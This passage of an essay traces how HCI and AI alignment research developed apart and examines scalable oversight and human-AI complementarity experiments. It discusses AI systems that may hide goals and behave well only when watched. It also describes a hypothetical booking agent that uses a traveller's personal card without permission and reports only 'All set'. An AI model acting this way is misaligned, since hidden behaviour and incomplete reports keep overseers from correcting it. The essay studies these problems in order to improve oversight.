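HCI researchers were also slow to engage with the other field. In 2020 Arzate Cruz and Igarashi wrote that HCI researchers would need more technical knowledge to contribute to interactive RL. Pang and colleagues found only 153 papers about large language models among the 4,077 published at CHI from 2020 to 2024, or just under 4%. They checked their keyword search by reading 200 of the papers it had excluded, and found one that it should have included. If that sample was typical, the search missed about 20 papers, too few to change the share much. The largest group among the 153, with 35 papers, dealt with writing and communication.

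Grudin had described the habit behind this delay. Graphical interfaces existed from the early 1960s, but CHI researchers took little notice until Apple's Macintosh made them a commercial success in 1985. If HCI researchers wait until a technology is about to reach the public, we would expect them to have turned to language models around the time of ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The systems described earlier fit this prediction, with ConstitutionMaker dating from 2023, EvalGen from 2024 and DxHF from 2025. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had settled the basic procedure for collecting comparisons, and few HCI researchers had been in a position to object.

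### What the reference lists show

Reference lists give a rough idea of how much each field read the other's work. For two alignment papers, the table counts references to work from CHI, UIST (a conference on interface technology) and IUI (the conference on intelligent user interfaces). For two HCI papers, it counts references to work on alignment or RLHF by researchers outside HCI.

| Paper | Items checked | Items from the other field |
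|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues (2017) | 45 references | 2 |
| Irving and Askell (2019) | 58 references | 1 |
| Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020) | 22 rows in a table of systems | 2 |
| Shi (2026) | First 20 references | 7 |

The three HCI references in the alignment papers are to Picbreeder, Knox and Stone's paper on far-sighted agents, and a 1983 paper cited for the Wizard of Oz technique. None is about people training classifiers. The two HCI papers refer to the other field more often, but the comparison favours HCI because both of these papers are about RL or alignment, which makes such references almost unavoidable.

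Four papers are far too few to measure either field, and the items checked differ between rows. Counting by conference also misses relevant work. For example, Irving and Askell cite a 2018 preprint on crowd workers who discuss their disagreements, a topic close to HCI research on crowdsourcing. Counting also gives a passing mention the same weight as a citation to work that a paper builds on.

Shi's reference list is also surprising because it includes no work with Amershi, Fails, Fogarty, Kulesza or Stumpf as first author, even though the paper is about interfaces through which people teach AI systems. HCI researchers who come to the subject through the alignment literature can miss their own field's earlier work.

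Larger studies suggest that HCI has become more inward-looking. Chen (2023), in *HCI Papers Cite HCI Papers, Increasingly So*, collected citations to papers published from 2010 to 2020 at CHI, UIST and CSCW, a conference on cooperative work. He checked whether each citing paper had appeared at one of 43 HCI venues. Newer papers had a lower ratio of citations from outside these venues to citations from within them, even when he counted only the first five years after publication.

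Chen acknowledges that HCI's own growth could produce this result. Suppose outsiders cite HCI papers 100 times in one year and 150 times some years later, while citations from within HCI rise from 100 to 300. The ratio of outside to inside citations falls from 1 to 0.5, even though outsiders cite HCI more often. CHI's growth makes this a real possibility. Chen's list of HCI venues also includes IUI and the main conference on human-robot interaction, so a roboticist who cites a CHI paper at either conference counts as an insider.

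Researchers on the other side may have been ignoring most of their neighbours, not HCI in particular. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023), in *We are Who We Cite*, studied about 77,000 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with language. They measured how widely these papers spread their citations with

diversity = 1 − Σ *p*²,

where *p* is the share of citations going to each field. If all citations go to one field, the score is 0. If 80% go to computer science and 20% to linguistics, it is 1 − (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.32. The actual score fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022, and only 2.6% of citations went to psychology. These figures can't show what happened to HCI, because the study counts it as part of computer science. They do show that researchers on language models came from a field that was reading less and less outside computing.

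Alignment has also been distant from AI ethics, which studies present harms such as social bias. Roytburg (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured 83.1% homophily in the two fields' literature, meaning that most links stayed within one field. Random links between two fields of equal size would give about 50%. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) found that 75% of AI ethics papers never refer to AI safety. Some of this distance is hostile, since 5.5% of the ethics papers that do refer to safety confront it directly. Alignment researchers have mostly overlooked HCI without attacking it, so mutual dislike probably does not explain the gap between those two fields.

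HCI may also have had influence that academic references don't record. *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (2023) found that patents cite 13.4% of 57,385 papers from HCI conferences. Pang and colleagues say that RLHF draws on HCI's methods. An engineer who builds a ranking screen may well use conventions from HCI research without knowing it, and that kind of influence is very hard to trace.

### The people who worked in both

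Horvitz, who wrote the CHI paper on mixed-initiative interfaces, was also president of the main AI association. Isbell, who helped create Cobot, co-wrote a 2005 paper on adaptive interfaces that Lieberman cites alongside Horvitz's. Cakmak studied how people teach robots and co-wrote the 2014 article with Knox, Amershi and Kulesza.

The two fields also had places to meet. The HCI and AI groups of the ACM, a computing society, jointly sponsored the IUI conference, where Stumpf, Kulesza, and Knox and Stone all presented work. In 2013 IUI held a workshop on interactive machine learning, where the leader of the protein project spoke. But Grudin thought that little IUI research had reached the main conferences of either field, and that IUI had moved towards AI since 1997 without moving towards CHI.

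*AI Magazine* published Grudin's history, Lieberman's appeal and the 2014 article, so AI researchers did not have to read HCI journals to learn about the problem. Ignorance can explain individual missing references, but not the whole separation very well.

When fields have little contact, a few people can provide much of the connection between them. Roytburg found that removing a small number of authors or papers from the safety and ethics network made the two sides much more separate. Knox had a similar role between HCI and preference-based RL, since his work on TAMER is the clearest link between them. More recently, *Position* (2024), a review of alignment research, searched HCI, language processing and machine learning conferences together and collected 34,190 papers.

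### Findings that came with an algorithm

The findings that reached preference-based alignment gave RL researchers something to add to a training algorithm. TAMER's central idea came with a learning rule, and Christiano and colleagues built a reward model on the same principle. COACH's experiment with the virtual dog came with a formula, and Jeon and colleagues included its account of feedback in their general model of human choices. Kulesza and colleagues' remedy for concept evolution, a way of arranging items on a screen, could not be used this way, and neither could Rosenthal and Dey's advice about what to show with a question.

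An algorithm can account for labellers' fatigue and changing standards. A designer could let the assumed error rate rise from 10% at the start of a session to 20% at the end, or give more weight to recent comparisons. But researchers who judged their work by Atari scores had little reason to translate the HCI finding into an algorithm.

The two fields therefore probably stayed apart mainly because they had different standards of evidence, including the habit of treating human error as a problem for algorithms to solve. Alignment's separate origins come second, because they explain where OpenAI's researchers looked when they did want to know more about people. The need for cheap judgements explains little beyond the loss of the tight loop. HCI's late arrival helped the early choices go unchallenged. Vocabulary had a smaller effect, and there is little evidence that rivalry for money and students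 played a part after 2012.

One important exception is the routine for checking labellers, which OpenAI acquired largely through Scale AI without any new algorithm. Methods can evidently pass between the fields through commercial practice when they don't through research papers. The explanation may also have been fitted to a few known cases. A fairer test would start with a list of HCI findings from 2003 to 2015. Someone unfamiliar with the later history could mark which findings came with a learning algorithm, and someone else could count how often alignment papers cite each one. If findings with and without an algorithm were cited about equally often, the main explanation would be wrong.

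## Is alignment a branch of human-centred computing?

Some HCI researchers think alignment should never have been a separate field. *HCC Is All You Need* (Gilbert, 2024) argues in a few paragraphs that alignment is a type of human-centred computing (HCC), a field that includes HCI.

### Gilbert's argument

Gilbert starts from what universities and companies now mean by alignment, which is making AI systems respect human intentions and values. Researchers often turn this into narrower technical problems, such as learning a reward function from what users want. But he says the broader goal is to make a complex technology do what people want.

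His next premise is that HCC already does this. For over 40 years, its researchers have asked who a technology is for, what those people want, how stable their wishes are, whether they can help design it, and whether it is good for them. Gilbert concludes that alignment belongs to HCC, and that alignment researchers should use HCC's theories and methods instead of reinventing them under new names. He adds that we may not need the word "alignment".

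He sets aside the kind of alignment associated with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. He writes that the term "alignment" rose to prominence among "AGI and crypto researchers/enthusiasts/grifters", and his subtitle limits the claim to "the sensible kind". That line is hard to draw because his example of sensible work on reward functions, the 2018 paper *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, also proposed that people use AI systems they have already trained to help judge more capable ones.

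Gilbert also gives the argument as an equation, "in an effort to observe norms". In simplified form, an aligned system is one that minimises

∫ L(AI, *h*) d*h*,

where L measures how badly the system fits one thing that people want, *h*, and the integral adds this up over everything they want. He then writes that all such systems are a subset of HCC, which only restates his conclusion. But the formula does expose two assumptions. One is that adding up people's wants is a fair way to settle conflicts between them, which many HCC researchers would dispute. The other is that somebody can measure L.

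The conclusion also depends on defining a field by its goal. A chemist who develops a better brake pad helps cars do what drivers want, but that doesn't make the chemistry a branch of HCC. Some alignment problems are also technical, and methods for studying people are little help in stopping a language model from drifting too far from its starting point during training. Gilbert's argument is most convincing for the parts of alignment that depend on finding out what people want.

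### What machine learning researchers would have to accept

The computer scientist Jessica Hullman replied on a statistics blog the same year. She agreed that HCI could help with alignment, but thought most machine learning researchers don't want what it offers. She compared HCI researchers to a consulting statistician. When a client brings a large, messy dataset and asks which technique to use, the statistician says the question needs different data altogether.

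Hullman thought machine learning researchers could probably handle narrower questions alone, such as how many answers a labeller should compare at once. She suspected the most useful research for these was in decision science or psychophysics, which studies how people perceive physical differences. OpenAI's early work gives her some support. After labellers rewarded copying in 2019, its researchers greatly improved their labelling procedure within about a year. But they still trained on a fixed idea of a good answer, the kind of assumption Hullman thinks HCI researchers are good at questioning.

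She doubted that machine learning researchers had much incentive to accept this help, because doing so would be slow and could mean starting again. She argued that anyone who wants to change another field has to learn it well enough to make concrete suggestions. For HCI researchers, that might mean becoming machine learning researchers for a while and publishing at machine learning conferences.

A reader asked for cases in which an HCI approach had made a team scrap its work and start over. Hullman described a project to display data on disease outbreaks for global health experts. The designers had expected to show calculated uncertainty, but they discovered that the larger uncertainty came from differences in data quality between places, which only the experts knew about. Because the designers had consulted the experts throughout, they never built the wrong system. Early consultation of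 this kind makes HCI's contribution hard to demonstrate, because it leaves no failed system to point to.

### When people can't judge the work

A more serious objection came from another reader, who did not see how a better user interface would help if a powerful AI system had a goal that conflicted with people's goals and could manipulate people to achieve it. Hullman answered that HCI covers much more than the interface, because it brings users' needs into every stage of design. She also said she did not expect HCI to solve many of the specific problems that machine learning researchers call alignment.

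The objection combines two difficulties. One is that the work may be too hard to check. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) uses the term scalable oversight for supervising AI systems that may be better than people at most of what a job requires. A labeller who can't follow a long program or a medical argument can only reward the version that looks better, so in Gilbert's terms, nobody can measure L.

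The other difficulty is that a system may behave well only when people can see what it is doing. Bayes' rule shows why this is a problem:

new odds of a hidden goal = old odds × Pr(observed behaviour, if there is a hidden goal) / Pr(observed behaviour, if there is not).

Suppose the overseers think there is a 10% chance that a system has a hidden goal. If the system would behave perfectly under observation with or without one, the chance is still 10% after 1,000 faultless answers. If a hidden goal would instead cause a visible slip in 1% of answers, and people would notice every slip, 300 faultless answers would reduce the chance to about 0.5%.

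A better interface can make slips easier to notice, but it can't help if there are none. Researchers then have to look for other evidence, perhaps in the model's internal activity, and finding it is mainly a machine learning problem.

### Oversight as a job done with tools

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) that helping people supervise more capable systems is "fundamentally an HCI problem". However advanced the system is, a person has to make a decision from some evidence, and how the evidence is presented affects that decision. Bridgers adds that people are by definition the source of information about human values. That is a good reason to keep asking people what they want, but it doesn't make them reliable judges of whether a program works.

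Jain and colleagues tested their approach on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's model Gemini. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of them correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the human raters were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Giving those sentences to the human raters raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

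Showing raters the search results and quotations the AI had found raised accuracy further, to 91.3%. When they also saw the AI's verdict and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. As raters gained practice, even the evidence alone stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of assistance made them less accurate.

Bowman and colleagues had also found that, in their experiments, people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than both the assistant alone and people without it.

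Two 2026 studies of a wider range of tasks were less encouraging. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found that combining human and AI judgements gave 69.3% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. They also split difficult questions into parts and gave people the parts the AI was unsure about. This helped with reading long texts and checking facts, but not with detecting deception. The researchers suspect that the AI had split up the topic of each conversation instead of the question of whether somebody in it was being deceptive.

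For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as spotting unsafe plans and dishonest answers. Groups of three unaided people were right on 62.5% of the questions and Anthropic's model Sonnet on 65.3%. The groups and Sonnet made different mistakes, so choosing the correct answer whenever either gave it would have been right 78.0% of the time. Pairing Sonnet with a second AI model would have helped less, because the two models' errors overlapped more. The researchers then gave people two kinds of help.

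| Help | Overall accuracy, unaided | Overall accuracy, with help | Accuracy where the model was wrong, unaided | Accuracy where the model was wrong, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three possible answers from Sonnet | 62.5% | 61.7% | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Task split into parts by Gemini | 62.5% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the models' mistakes. With Gemini's help they even looked like better overseers, because they agreed with it more often when it was right. The study was not designed to isolate the effect of the help, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the drop in corrections. Still, the result shows why Rosenthal and Dey's finding that people label more accurately when they see a program's guess is not enough for oversight, since an overseer is most useful when the program is wrong.

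People also have to want to check a model's output. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists sustained motivation as a requirement for overseers, alongside understanding and control. A reader of Hullman's post described users who soon ignored instructions to verify a model's predictions, and Hullman doubted that designers could change this if users had no incentive to verify them.

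These experiments support Jain and colleagues' claim for cases where there is evidence of a mistake that people could recognise. They are weaker evidence about systems that greatly exceed human ability, because the researchers needed questions with known answers to score the results. Irving and Askell had suspected in 2019 that help from debating AI systems would improve the decisions of a good judge but amplify the biases of a poor one.

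There is also little evidence from practice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods in production. However, this depends on which methods count as scalable oversight. Jain and colleagues include constitutional AI, and Anthropic trains Claude with a constitution.

Alignment therefore overlaps with HCC but is not wholly part of it. Finding out what people want and helping them judge evidence are HCC problems, even when the system is very advanced. Getting evidence of a goal that a system doesn't show in its behaviour is not an HCC problem, although people will need help interpreting that evidence.

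### Alignment as something that happens during use

Several HCI researchers have tried to connect the fields without deciding which contains the other. In an account first published in 2023, Terry and colleagues divide the use of an AI system into three stages. In specification alignment, the person and the system agree on what to do. A coding assistant asked to "Write a TODO app" might reply that it will write one in JavaScript that lets users add and delete items. Process alignment covers how the system will do the work. In evaluation alignment, the system helps the person check the result, for example by running the program in a safe test environment.

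Terry and colleagues distinguish checking that a result is correct from understanding it, and acknowledge that people may never fully understand the work of models that outperform every expert. Even checking can be too hard. For example, twelve referees spent four years on a computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, and could not certify it. Terry and colleagues deliberately say little about deceptive AI or systems that exploit loopholes in their instructions, so they don't answer the hidden-goal objection.

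*Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the review published as *Position*, covers 411 papers selected from 34,213. It argues that alignment runs in two directions, with developers adapting AI to people and people learning to understand, criticise and work with AI. The review found that machine learning researchers rely heavily on ratings and rankings, which HCI researchers seldom study. HCI researchers let people communicate through sketches, gestures and other signals that developers rarely use in training.

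Unlike Terry and colleagues, Shen and colleagues discuss systems that mislead people or seek power. They call for ways to inspect and interrupt such systems, but leave the methods to future research. Their phrase "aligning humans to AI" is also risky, because people can adapt to a bad system without making it any better, as when a user gives up on a feature that never works.

In SPEAR, Long and Chilton argue that adaptation counts as alignment only if people's expectations come to match what the system can do. They add two stages to Terry and colleagues' three: adaptation, which covers what an agent should remember about a user, and recalibration, which covers how the user's trust and habits should change. For example, a traveller might accept a less convenient airport once to save $100, and the agent might then apply the same trade-off to every trip. After several good bookings, the traveller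 might stop reading the full itinerary.

Another example in SPEAR shows a problem that better interaction can fix. An agent booking a conference flight finds that the company's payment account has expired. It uses the traveller's personal card instead and reports, "Your flight is booked. All set." A labeller who saw only that message would probably reward the agent. A labeller or traveller who could see the change of card could object. SPEAR is a position paper with no experiment, so it does not show how often people would notice such a change, or how many confirmations they would tolerate.

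### Full rooms and trained models

Interest in joint work has grown. *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, a 2025 workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR, focused on training methods that could respond to changes in the world and in people's values. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2026) report in *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* that it received more than 100 submissions. A related session at CHI 2025 drew over 100 people and filled the room. Their paper proposed a three-hour workshop for CHI 2026, with a researcher from OpenAI as one of two keynote speakers. The conference programme lists it next to another workshop, on using human expertise to test AI systems.

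These figures don't show that any developer has trained a model differently because of the workshops. The organisers' aims include shared research agendas and practical strategies for building human values into AI systems. These might affect training later, but attendance figures don't measure that. Better evidence would be a developer that credited this work for a change in its procedure, such as letting labellers revise earlier judgements, and compared the resulting model with one trained the old way.

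Researchers have shown that closer interaction can be used in training. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes a system that breaks a complicated request into small decisions that a non-expert can make. The user helps to specify the task while the model is working on it, and the system uses signals from those interactions as rewards in reinforcement learning.
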